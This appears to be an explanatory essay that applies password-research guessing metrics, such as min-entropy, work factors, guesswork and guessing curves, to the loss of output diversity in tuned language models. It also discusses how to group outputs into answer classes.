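# Measuring the loss of output diversity in tuned language models with guessing metrics from password research

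## Tuned models, narrower answers and the idea of guessing

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers people rate highly. Tuning makes these models useful to most people, but it also tends to make them repetitive. Asked the same open question a hundred times, a tuned model usually gives less varied answers than the untuned model it came from. Researchers mostly measure this loss by checking how similar the outputs are to one another. Password research suggests measuring it by how many guesses someone would need to hit the model's answer.

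### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any prompt it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the model produces a marker for the end. The probability of a whole output is the product of the steps:

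p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(stop | x, y)

For each prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over complete outputs y, and each run draws one sample from it.

For very short answers, a researcher can compute this distribution without sampling. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did so for requests for a random integer, scoring every number in the range with and without a leading space and adding the two probabilities. The calculation has to include the probability that the model stops after the number, because otherwise the probability of the answer "1" would include all the cases in which the model went on to write "17".

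Two common settings change how the software draws tokens without changing the model. Temperature, written T, raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at a temperature close to zero the top token is drawn almost every time. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. With p at 0.8, the third token in the example is discarded and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

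Raising the temperature makes a repetitive model more varied, but only up to a point. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that next-token distributions tend to have a sharp peak and a long tail that mixes sensible and nonsensical tokens. Much of the probability that a higher temperature takes from the peak therefore goes to nonsense. The peak can also be too steep to flatten. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities. On some of these tasks, the top option led the runner-up by more than a million to one. Reducing such odds to a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, but the interface allows a maximum of 2.

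### From base model to tuned model

Tuning usually happens in stages. The Olmo 3 family is a convenient example because its makers published the model after each stage, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes what went into each one.

A base model has learned only to predict text. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, for example, learned from about 6 trillion tokens. If the prompt is a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both patterns occur in ordinary writing.

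Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example answers to prompts. The model still learns to predict text, but from a much smaller and more uniform collection. For the "Think" version of Olmo 3, that collection was about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models.

Preference tuning makes preferred answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score new answers from those comparisons, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs. Olmo 3 Think's DPO training used around 200,000 pairs.

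Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards replaces the preference with a test. The model tries to solve a maths problem or write a program, software checks the result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Olmo 3 Think went through this stage last, on about 105,000 prompts.

Not every model goes through all of these stages, and developers use the label "instruction-tuned" for almost anything that comes after the base model. This makes it hard to attribute an effect to a single stage when only the base and final models are public.

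### Diversity collapse and the people it affects

In diversity collapse, a model's distribution over answers to one prompt becomes narrower after tuning. For example, Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, and the vast majority of its answers were Valparaíso, Chile, though thousands of other cities would have done as well.

The Valparaíso case shows a narrow distribution, but without a base model for comparison, we can't tell whether tuning narrowed it. Ansari's integer experiment includes base models. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's gemma-3-4b spreads its probability fairly evenly, and moving 13.5% of it would make the distribution uniform. The tuned version puts practically all of its probability on 17 when the start of its answer is fixed in advance. Ansari compared 15 base models with their tuned counterparts,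 and the tuned model's distribution was less uniform in every pair.

A predictable choice of number does little harm, but other uses depend more on variety. The most obvious is repeated sampling, where someone draws many solutions to a hard problem in the hope that one works. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If all k samples take the same wrong approach, the extra ones are wasted. Karouzos and colleagues found a mild case of this on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. With one attempt, Olmo 3 Think scored 87.7% and Olmo 3 Instruct 81.2%, but with sixteen attempts Think scored 95.7% and Instruct 98.2%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap at sixteen attempts is about four problems.

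A comparison on algebra problems is more convincing because it holds single-attempt accuracy fixed. Two versions of Olmo 3 each got about 49% right, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking the most common answer out of sixteen raised that version's accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the other.

The loss of diversity also affects readers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 responses described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. This repetition is a problem only when many people ask, or when one person asks repeatedly and expects something new.

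Some researchers use models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a description of a person and treat its reply as one sample of the opinions such people hold. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each pair of person and question 50 times, and for 57% of the pairs it gave the same reply every time. A poll built on these replies would miss most of the disagreement among similar people.

Narrower answers most directly harm anyone who needs an output to be hard to predict. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got the same 16-character string 18 times. This weakness is visible only when many passwords are compared. On its own, each copy looks strong, and a popular password-strength tool rated a Claude password of this kind as excellent.

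### The same problem in password research

Password researchers had met this difficulty well before language models became popular. Joseph Bonneau, then finishing a doctorate at Cambridge, summarised his approach in *The science of password guessing*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the university security group's blog. He treated a population's passwords as draws from a very skewed distribution, in which a few passwords are extremely common and a vast number are rare. Researchers can see only a sample of this distribution, and even a huge sample leaves out much of it. Working with Yahoo, Bonneau collected nearly 70 million passwords, the largest such collection at the time. More than half of the users had a password that nobody else in the data shared, and new passwords kept appearing until the end of the collection.

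An attacker who wants to break into accounts tries the most common password first, then the next most common, and stops when further guesses are no longer worth the effort. The useful measure is therefore the share of the population that a given number of guesses covers. Shannon entropy, the best-known measure of uncertainty, does not give that share, and Bonneau found it essentially impossible to estimate from password data.

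How hard something is to guess also depends on how long the guesser persists. Bonneau found that passwords offer about 5 to 10 bits of security against an attacker limited to between 1 and 100 guesses, which makes them as hard to guess as a random choice among 32 to 1,024 equally likely options. Against an attacker who wants to break half of all accounts, the figure for most password collections is 15 to 25 bits, or roughly 33,000 to 33 million options. Because both figures can describe the same population, a single number is a poor summary. It helps to plot the number of guesses needed against the share of draws they cover, which gives a guessing curve.

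A tuned model fits this description closely. It has a few common answers and a long tail of others, most of which will not appear in any sample of practical size. In the analogy, the model corresponds to the population of users, and one sampled answer to one user's password. The guesser is anyone who knows which answers are most likely and tries them in order.

The method carries over easily to language models because it needs only frequencies. Yahoo scrambled the passwords with a secret key and then destroyed the key, so Bonneau worked from counts without ever reading a password. Counts are also enough for model outputs, once someone has decided which outputs are the same answer. That decision is much harder for stories or programs than for passwords, where two strings either match or differ. More data is easier to get from models, though, because a researcher can usually just sample again.

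### Where the analogy stops

A predictable password is always a bad one, but predictability is not a fault in most of what people ask of a language model, and a correct answer should often be predictable. If a model correctly names the capital of France on every attempt, its distribution contains a single answer, so a guesser needs only one guess. A base model that sometimes answers Lyon is harder to guess but less accurate.

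Some of what looks like diversity collapse is the removal of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this from real narrowing on tasks with checkable answers, by measuring how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct outputs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On HumanEval less than 10% remained, and on the maths tasks 57 to 64% did. They used a separate language model to measure how different the outputs were, with 16 samples per prompt, and a guessing metric could well divide the loss differently. Still, the results vary so much between tasks that no single conclusion about narrowing is likely to hold for all of them.

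A narrower set of answers may be better, even where many answers are acceptable. On a creative-writing task, the same team found that the tuned Olmo 3 models lost 63% of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Narrowing can also make answers worse. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, taking the majority answer made every model less accurate because the models had converged on the misconception. A guessing metric would show high predictability in both cases, so someone still has to judge the quality of the answers separately.

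### How far researchers have taken the idea

In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of an English text until they got it right, and used the number of attempts to bound the entropy of English, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) recounts. Several lines of recent work on language models come close to using guessing metrics.

Ansari's study is probably the closest. It gives exact probabilities for every integer in a range, before and after tuning, and the data are public. Sorting each list from most to least probable and taking the running total would produce a guessing curve. Ansari instead reports distance from the uniform distribution, and compares base models only with finished tuned ones, so the study cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning. Jang and colleagues separate the stages for one model family, OLMo-2, and find that answers drift further from the requested distribution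 at each stage, including DPO. They also report a distance rather than a number of guesses.

*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest mathematical connection. It proves that the expected number of independent draws needed to hit a model's output cannot fall below a limit set by one of the Rényi entropies, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to common answers. The paper aims to identify which answers to trust. When the fifth of maths problems with the highest values of a related score were set aside, one model's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% on the remaining problems. The paper does not compare models before and after tuning.

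Other researchers measure concentration without counting guesses. Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimate how many plausible next steps a model has at each point in a text. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, score a set of texts by how unlikely each one is under a base model, given the others. Even Irregular, which studied passwords, estimated their strength with Shannon entropy.

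As of December 2026, no published study appears to have plotted full guessing curves for one model before and after preference tuning, so the existing evidence is mostly in other units. Anyone can convert published counts of how often each answer occurred into numbers of guesses. Similarity scores may suggest that a model became easier to guess, but readers can't calculate the number of guesses from them alone.

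## The guessing metrics and what each one measures

All guessing metrics start from a list of the N possible answers to one prompt, sorted by probability so that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_N. Someone draws an answer from this distribution and hides it. A guesser who has the list names one answer at a time and learns only whether each guess is right. The best strategy is to work down the list from the top, so an answer's guess number is its rank.

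*Guessing human-chosen secrets* (Bonneau, 2012), the doctoral thesis that sets out most of these metrics, assumes that the guesser knows the probabilities exactly. Few real attackers do, but the assumption keeps the attacker's skill from affecting the measurement. Earlier researchers ran password-cracking software and reported how many accounts it broke, so their results depended heavily on their word lists. *The science of guessing*, Bonneau's shorter paper on the same work, describes a team that re-examined an older set of stolen passwords and broke them about a hundred times more efficiently just by choosing a better list.

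### Two distributions with the same entropy

Shannon entropy is H = Σ pᵢ · lg(1/pᵢ), where lg is the base-2 logarithm. Two distributions can have the same entropy even if their most likely answers have very different probabilities. In a made-up example, distribution A has one answer with probability 1/2 and 1,024 others with probability 1/2048 each, while distribution B has 64 equally likely answers. The entropy of A is ½ · 1 + ½ · 11 = 6 bits, and the entropy of B is lg 64, which is also 6 bits.

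A and B take the same average number of questions to search if the guesser may ask about whole sets of answers, such as "Is it one of these 32?" For B, six questions that each halve the remaining options will always find the answer. For A, the guesser first asks about the common answer, which is correct half the time. Otherwise, ten more questions are enough to search the other 1,024, so the average is also six. Shannon entropy measures this kind of search, to within one question. But someone guessing at a login page can't ask whether a password is in the first half of a list, and A and B are very different for a guesser who has to name answers one at a time.

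### Counting guesses

Min-entropy measures how easily someone can guess a value in a single attempt (Reyzin, 2011, *Some Notions of Entropy for Cryptography*). It is −lg p₁, so it depends only on p₁, the probability of the most likely answer. A has a min-entropy of 1 bit and B has 6 bits.

The success rate, λ_β = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β, is the chance that a guesser succeeds within a fixed number of tries, β. The mathematician Serdar Boztaş first defined it formally. It suits a website that locks an account after ten wrong passwords. Ten guesses succeed 50.4% of the time against A and 15.6% against B. The first guess accounts for nearly all of the success rate against A.

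The α-work-factor, µ_α, is the smallest number of guesses that succeeds with probability at least α. For a success rate of one half, A needs 1 guess and B needs 32, but for three quarters, A needs 513 and B needs 48. The idea comes from John Pliam's *The Disparity between Work and Entropy in Cryptology* (1998), which used work factors to challenge the common belief that entropy indicates how much work an attack takes.

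A guesser who never gives up needs a different measure, the average number of guesses until success:

G = Σ i · pᵢ

Massey's *Guessing and Entropy* (1994) analysed this quantity without naming it. Christian Cachin later called it "guessing entropy" and Pliam called it "guesswork". "Mean guesswork" is the clearer name, because the quantity is measured in guesses and isn't an entropy. It is 257.25 for A and 32.5 for B. Few attempts on A take close to 257 guesses, since half end after one guess and the other half take 513.5 on average.

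Bonneau added α-guesswork, which combines the last two measures. The work factor counts the whole list of guesses even when an early one succeeds, while a real guesser stops as soon as a guess is right. α-guesswork is the average number of guesses for someone who stops on success and otherwise gives up after µ_α tries:

G_α = (1 − s) · µ_α + Σ i · pᵢ, with the sum running from i = 1 to µ_α

Here s is the success rate the guesser actually reaches, which can be slightly higher than α because guesses come in whole numbers. Against A with α = 0.75, the guesser fails a quarter of the time and makes 513 guesses each time it fails, which adds 128.25 to the average. The successes add 64.9, for a total of about 193. Against B the total is about 30. When α is 1, the guesser never gives up and α-guesswork equals mean guesswork.

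### From guesses to bits

Some of these metrics are percentages and others are counts, which makes them awkward to compare. Boztaş used the term "effective key length" for a version of the work factor in bits, at a success rate of one half, and Bonneau extended it to the other metrics. The method is to find the uniform distribution that would give the same value of the metric and report the base-2 logarithm of its size. Against N equally likely answers, for example, β guesses succeed with probability β/N. A distribution with success rate λ_β is therefore as hard to guess as a uniform one with β/λ_β answers. A tilde marks the converted metrics:

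λ̃_β = lg(β / λ_β)

µ̃_α = lg(µ_α / s)

G̃_α = lg(2 · G_α / s − 1) − lg(2 − s)

The second formula divides by the success rate reached, s, rather than the target, α. Bonneau illustrates the reason with surnames in South Korea, where about 22% of people are called Kim. One guess is enough for any target up to 22%. Dividing by the target would give 6.6 bits for a target of 1% and 10 bits for a target of 0.1%, even though the guesser makes the same single guess. Dividing by s gives 2.2 bits for both.

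The third formula starts from the number of guesses per success, G_α/s. Someone who keeps guessing among N equally likely answers until they find the right one needs (N + 1)/2 guesses on average, so g guesses per success correspond to 2g − 1 answers. The last term corrects for giving up early. Each wrong guess rules out one answer, so the next guess is more likely to succeed. A guesser who tries only once against each of many hidden answers needs about N guesses per success, nearly twice as many as one who persists.

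With this correction, all the metrics give the same result for a uniform distribution over N answers. The top answer has probability 1/N, so min-entropy is lg N. The success rate λ_β is β/N, and dividing β by it gives N. The work factor is αN when that is a whole number, and dividing it by α also gives N. For α-guesswork, the expression inside the first logarithm is (2 − α)N, and the correction removes the factor 2 − α. Cryptographers had little use for the distinctions between the metrics because they mostly work with keys that a computer picks uniformly at random.

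For the two example distributions, the conversions give:

| Metric | A | B | A, in bits | B, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, 1 guess (min-entropy in bits) | 50% | 1.6% | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Success rate, 10 guesses | 50.4% | 15.6% | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Work factor, α = 0.5 | 1 | 32 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Work factor, α = 0.75 | 513 | 48 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| α-guesswork, α = 0.75 | 193.1 | 30.4 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
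| Mean guesswork | 257.25 | 32.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Number of answers | 1,025 | 64 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

### Reading a guessing curve

A guessing curve can show either the work factor or the α-guesswork. The horizontal axis is the success rate α, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the effective key length in bits. Plotting raw guess counts instead would flatten the left half of the curve against the horizontal axis, because the counts near α = 1 are so large.

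The left end of the curve is the min-entropy. If the curve shows the work factor, its right end is the logarithm of the number of answers. A uniform distribution gives a horizontal line, because a guesser who settles for a lower success rate gains no efficiency. A curve that rises steeply from a low start indicates a few very common answers and a long tail of rare ones.

The curve for B is flat at 6 bits. The curve for A stays at 1 bit up to α = 0.5, then climbs quickly and ends at 10 bits. The two cross at 33 guesses, where both success rates are 33/64, or about 52%. A is easier to guess with fewer than 33 guesses and B is easier with more, so neither distribution is more predictable overall.

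Curves for real data cross too. Bonneau compared 204,508 four-digit unlock codes from an iPhone app with about 1.8 million four-digit sequences from passwords for RockYou, a gaming website whose passwords leaked in 2009. Three guesses hit 9.2% of the iPhone codes and 8.0% of the RockYou sequences, so the iPhone codes were easier for a guesser with very few tries. At a success rate of one half, the RockYou sequences were easier, with an α-guesswork of 8.8 bits compared with 10.1 bits for the iPhone codes. A random four-digit code would give 13.3 bits at every success rate.

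Picking one standard value of α doesn't solve this problem. Bonneau proved that for any two success rates below 1, some distribution has effective key lengths at those rates that differ by as many bits as one likes. A comparison therefore needs the whole curve, unless a real limit, such as the number of attempts a website allows, determines which value of α to use.

These metrics have since become standard in research on passwords and similar secrets. In *Quantifying the Security of Recognition Passwords* (2018), Liu, Sugrim and colleagues applied them to signatures and gestures drawn on a touchscreen, after finding a way to group drawings that count as the same.

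### Bounds between the metrics

Although the metrics can disagree widely, they all lie between two limits:

min-entropy ≤ G̃_α ≤ µ̃_α ≤ lg N

The success-rate metric λ̃_β lies between the same limits. No answer is more probable than the top one, so β guesses succeed with probability at most β · p₁, and the effective key length can't fall below −lg p₁. The β most common of N answers have a combined probability of at least β/N, so the effective key length can't exceed lg N. Min-entropy is the lower limit, which makes it the cautious choice for anyone who needs an output to be hard to guess. However, it can greatly underestimate the difficulty for a persistent guesser, as A shows.

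Within these limits, α-guesswork and the work factor differ by at most lg(1/(1 − s)), which is 1 bit when the guesser succeeds half the time and less at lower success rates. (Bonneau prints this bound with its sign reversed in a summary table but uses it correctly in the proofs.) So if a study reports only that a list of a certain size covered a certain share of cases, readers can calculate the work factor in bits, and for shares up to one half they will know the α-guesswork to within a bit.

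Effective key lengths generally don't add up across separate draws, so summing bits across prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose a guesser has to name two independent answers from A as a pair. Each answer alone has a work factor of 1 bit at a success rate of one half, so the sum is 2 bits. But the most common pair has a probability of only 1/4, so to reach one half the guesser also has to try 1,024 pairs that combine the common answer with a rare one. This makes the effective key length 11 bits. Bonneau proved that the sum can also be too high, because several values together can be hardly more difficult to guess than the hardest one alone.

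### Where Shannon entropy and mean guesswork fail

Even cryptographers once commonly believed that entropy measures guessing difficulty. Malone and Sullivan's *Guesswork is not a substitute for Entropy* cites a widely read cryptography FAQ that told readers an attacker would typically find a key within 2^H guesses. The belief was easy to hold because the formula for the mean guesswork of a uniform distribution, (2^H + 1)/2, also gives reasonable estimates for random distributions. When Malone and Sullivan generated a million of these over 2 to 20 symbols, the true mean was always between about 0.7 and 1 times the formula's value. But random distributions are rarely very skewed. For A, the formula gives 32.5 guesses, and the true mean is about eight times higher.

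Massey had already proved that if the entropy H is at least 2 bits, mean guesswork is at least 2^(H−2) + 1, which is 17 guesses for both A and B. Rioul (2021), in *Variations on a Theme by Massey*, improved the bound to 2^H/e + 1/2, or about 24 guesses. There is no matching upper bound. In an example that uses Massey's construction, one answer has a probability of 99.98% and the rest is spread evenly over 999,999 others. The entropy is below 0.01 bits, but the mean is 101 guesses.

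The lower bound also doesn't help against an attacker who is willing to give up. *Entropy Definition*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, describes a distribution much like A but with a far longer tail. One number has probability 1/2, and about 2^160 others share the rest equally. The entropy is about 81 bits, which seems enough for an 80-bit encryption key, yet an attacker would guess the key on the first try half the time. Bonneau proved more generally that, for any success rate below 1, the effective key length can fall below the Shannon entropy by any number of bits.

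Mean guesswork has the opposite weakness, because a few extremely rare answers can dominate it. In the RockYou leak of about 32 million passwords, at least twenty users had passwords that looked like random strings of 32 hexadecimal digits. There are 2^128 such strings, so finding one takes more than 2^127 guesses on average. These users made up more than 1 in 2^21 of the total, so the mean for the whole site is at least 2^106 guesses, whatever everyone else chose. By contrast, Bonneau estimated that breaking half of the RockYou accounts was about as hard as guessing a random 20-bit string.

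Language models could easily produce the same distortion. If a base model occasionally writes a long string of nonsense and tuning stops it from doing so, mean guesswork could fall enormously even if the common answers stayed just as common. Partial guessing metrics at moderate success rates would barely change. Bonneau also found that mean guesswork, like Shannon entropy, can't be estimated well from a sample of realistic size.

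### Rényi entropy and Arikan's bounds

Shannon entropy and min-entropy belong to one family, which the mathematician Alfréd Rényi described in 1961. The Rényi entropy of order q is:

H_q = 1/(1 − q) · lg Σ pᵢ^q

The order q of Rényi entropy controls how much weight common answers get. *Improved Bounds on Lossless Source Coding and Guessing Moments via Rényi Measures* (Sason and Verdú, 2018) lists the special cases. At q = 0, every possible answer counts equally and the entropy is lg N, where N is the number of possible answers. As q approaches 1, it approaches Shannon entropy. At q = 2, it depends only on the collision probability, and as q grows without limit, it approaches min-entropy.

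Rényi entropy never increases as its order q rises. For A it is 10.0 bits at order 0, 9.1 at order 1/2, 6.0 at order 1, 2.0 at order 2 and 1.0 as q approaches infinity. For B it is 6 bits at every order. The two are therefore equal only at order 1, which is Shannon entropy.

Erdal Arikan, an information theorist, connected this family to guessing. The order that matters for mean guesswork is 1/2, which gives rare answers more weight than Shannon entropy does. Arikan proved an upper and a lower bound:

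2^(H at order 1/2) / (1 + ln N) ≤ G ≤ 2^(H at order 1/2)

For A, the bounds are about 69 and 545 guesses, and the true mean is 257. For B, they are about 12 and 64, and the true mean is 32.5. The bounds are loose, but they distinguish A from B, which no bound based on Shannon entropy alone could do.

*A Unified Framework for Problems on Guessing, Source Coding and Task Partitioning (2019)* gives the general version, for the average of the number of guesses raised to a power ρ, known as the ρ-th moment. A higher power gives more weight to the longest searches. The matching Rényi entropy has order 1/(1 + ρ), which is 1/2 for the ordinary mean (ρ = 1) and 1/3 for the average square (ρ = 2). The order approaches zero as ρ grows and rare answers matter more.

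The link to Rényi entropy is useful for long sequences. Sason and Verdú point out that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, so sorting them soon becomes impossible, but the Rényi entropy of a sequence of independent symbols is the sum of the symbols' entropies. A short list of answers doesn't need the link, because anyone can sort the list and add up the guesses.

For strings of zeros and ones in which each symbol is independently a one with probability 0.1, Malone and Sullivan's formula gives a growth rate for mean guesswork of 0.68 bits per symbol, while the Shannon entropy is only 0.47 bits per symbol. The difference persists however long the string becomes, because rare strings take so many guesses that they dominate the mean. Tokens in a model's output aren't independent, but Malone and Sullivan extended the result to chains in which each symbol depends on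 the one before.

*Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* (Christiansen and Duffy, 2012) showed that, for long sequences and under certain conditions, Shannon entropy is the growth rate of the average logarithm of the number of guesses. Averaging the logarithms keeps a few enormous searches from dominating the average. Because the result is about long sequences, it doesn't justify relying on Shannon entropy for one-word answers.

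### Results from 69 million passwords

Bonneau applied these metrics to the Yahoo passwords, which came from 69,301,337 users over 48 hours in May 2011. The most common password belonged to 1.08% of users, which gives a min-entropy of 6.5 bits. For an online attacker with ten guesses per account, the effective key length was 9.1 bits, so ten guesses would open about 1.8% of accounts.

An offline attacker, who has stolen the scrambled passwords and can test unlimited guesses, faces passwords that are harder to guess. The α-guesswork was 17.6 bits for a quarter of accounts and 21.6 bits for half of them. Bonneau's rule of thumb is that passwords provide 10 bits of security against online guessing and 20 bits against offline guessing. The offline estimates are less certain because they rely partly on a statistical model of the rare passwords.

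These figures varied less between groups of users than Bonneau had expected. Across the groups large enough to study, the figure for ten guesses ranged from 7.5 to 10.9 bits, and the figure for breaking half the accounts ranged from 17.0 to 26.6 bits.

Some differences appeared at only one end of the curve. Yahoo users who had stored a payment card by using its shopping service were harder to attack with ten guesses, at 10.5 bits, but no harder than anyone else for an attacker who wanted half the accounts. They avoided the worst passwords but otherwise chose much like everyone else, which a single summary number would probably have hidden.

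Bonneau also tested how much a guesser loses by using one group's 1,000 most common passwords to attack another group. In the worst case, a Vietnamese-language list opened 2.1% of French speakers' accounts, while the French speakers' own list opened 10.0%. A single global list did much better. Switching from it to a group's own list improved the success rate by a factor of 2.2 at most, for Portuguese speakers. A guesser can therefore do well against passwords without knowing the exact distribution. Something similar may be true of language models, since most of the 25 models that Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

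## Deciding which outputs count as the same answer

Every metric in the previous section requires a list of answers and their probabilities. Two essays or two programs can differ in wording but agree in substance, so a researcher first has to sort the outputs into answer classes, which are groups that count as the same answer.

The choice of which outputs count as the same answer can easily affect measured diversity more than any real difference between models does. Suppose a model always gives the same solution to a problem but makes ten independent choices between two equally likely wordings, producing 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely strings. The effective key length at every success rate is 10 bits if we compare strings and 0 if we compare solutions. If the solution varied too, the wording would still add 10 bits to the min-entropy without adding information about the solution.

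Ecologists take the same step when they sort specimens into species before measuring diversity. Language researchers are less consistent in how they measure it. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) found about 80 different measures in 188 papers, and most of the papers didn't justify their choice.

### Ways to form answer classes

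The simplest rule is to remove differences assumed not to matter, such as capital letters and stray spaces, and then count identical strings as the same answer. This works for numbers and city names, but it separates answers that differ only in phrasing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The min-entropy is 1 bit if these count as three different answers, and 0.15 bits if the two correct ones are merged. Normalisation can also merge too much, since capital letters do matter in a password.

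Programs allow a stricter test of substance because researchers can run them. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats two programs as equivalent if they return identical outputs on every test input. If the tests miss an unusual case, programs that differ only in that case count as the same answer. The rule also ignores method, so a slow sorting program and a fast one count as the same answer.

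Syntax trees, which represent the structure of programs, can be used to tell apart programs that use different methods. Shypula and colleagues standardize variable names and then measure how many small pieces two programs' trees share. To sort programs into classes with this measure, a researcher would have to pick a threshold above which two programs count as the same. Any threshold will misclassify some programs, because rewriting a loop changes much of the tree but not the algorithm, while swapping "less than" for "greater than" barely changes the tree but can reverse the result.

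For text, Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in one class if each implies the other, given the question. They use a small language model to test this, and on short answers its results matched human labels 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. In longer texts, one extra detail is enough to break the implication in one direction, so *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) replaces this test with a looser judgement of similarity. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct accounts of heating ice that fail the test because they present the information in a different order.

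Embeddings tend to err the other way. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory with the claim that he is not, and got a similarity of 0.94 out of 1. When they clustered the claims in their study both ways, clusters based on implication scored 4.17 out of 5 for how much their members had in common, and clusters based on embeddings scored 3.48. But 13.8% of the claims they checked that implication had left unclustered did belong in a cluster, compared with 0.4% for embeddings. The team didn't tune the embedding method, so the comparison may be a little unfair to it.

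The last option is to have a language model judge the answers according to a written definition. Under a popular definition from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), two answers are different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names is therefore the same story. *NoveltyBench* applies the definition to pairs of answers with a small trained classifier, which matched human labels 79% of the time. *MemBubble* (2026) uses the same definition but shows a judge all the answers to a prompt at once and asks it to group them.

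A single definition of sameness may not suit every task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) compares strategies for maths problems, and elements such as plot and setting for stories. The researchers had people label 105 pairs of answers as the same or different, then checked how well each method matched the majority. Judges given the type of task reached correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embeddings and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. The judges were weakest on creative writing, where people also disagreed most. The test left out maths because the annotators lacked the training, so it provides little evidence of how well judges recognise solution strategies or algorithms.

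### When similarity doesn't produce classes

Grouping outputs into classes requires a transitive relation, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes this as part of the strongest assumption that current methods make. Rules that give each output a label and compare the labels, such as comparing programs by their results on fixed tests, are always transitive. Rules that compare outputs in pairs often aren't. For example, story B may share a plot with story A and a twist with story C, although A and C have little in common.

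Suppose a model writes A and C with probability 0.4 each and B with probability 0.2, and a judge matches B with both of the others but doesn't match A with C. Researchers have resolved such cases in several ways:

- Zhang and colleagues compare each new output with one random member of every existing class and put it in the first class that matches. If A comes first and B joins it, C may be compared with either one, so the result depends on chance.
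- *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each new output with all earlier ones. The order A, B, C gives one class, but A, C, B gives two.
- *Intent Factored Generation* compares every pair and puts all linked outputs together. The order no longer matters, but a chain of small resemblances can join outputs that have nothing in common.

With one class, the min-entropy is 0 bits. With two, the most common answer has probability 0.6, so the min-entropy is 0.74 bits. The outputs and the judge's verdicts are the same in both cases.

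Mistakes also build up in large samples. If a classifier wrongly matches 5% of pairs of different answers, a new answer compared with 20 existing classes has a 64% chance of joining one of them by mistake (assuming the errors are independent). These mistakes would merge rare answers into common ones, making the model's outputs look easier to guess than they are.

Guessing can be measured without classes. Cryptographers who work with noisy data, such as fingerprints, use fuzzy min-entropy, which *Secure Sketch for All Noisy Sources (Noisy)* (2019) describes. A guess succeeds if it falls within a set distance of the hidden value, so the metric depends on the single guess that covers the most probability. In the example, guessing B covers all three stories, so the fuzzy min-entropy is 0 bits. Extending this to a whole guessing curve is harder because different guesses can cover overlapping areas,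 and the best set of ten guesses may not include the best single guess. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) includes among its methods an entropy based on degrees of similarity, which can represent answers that are related without being equivalent but doesn't give a number of guesses.

### What merging does to the metrics

Coarser classes never make a model's output look harder to guess. Coarsening merges classes, so two classes with probabilities a and b become one class with probability a + b.

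1. The largest probability can't fall, so min-entropy can't rise.
2. For q > 1, (a + b)^q ≥ a^q + b^q, so the sum in the Rényi formula can't fall, and its factor 1/(1 − q) is negative. For 0 < q < 1, the inequality reverses and the factor is positive. Either way H_q can't rise, and Shannon entropy follows as q approaches 1.

The guessing curve behaves the same way. Merging classes never reduces the total probability of the top β classes, so reaching a given success rate never takes more guesses than before.

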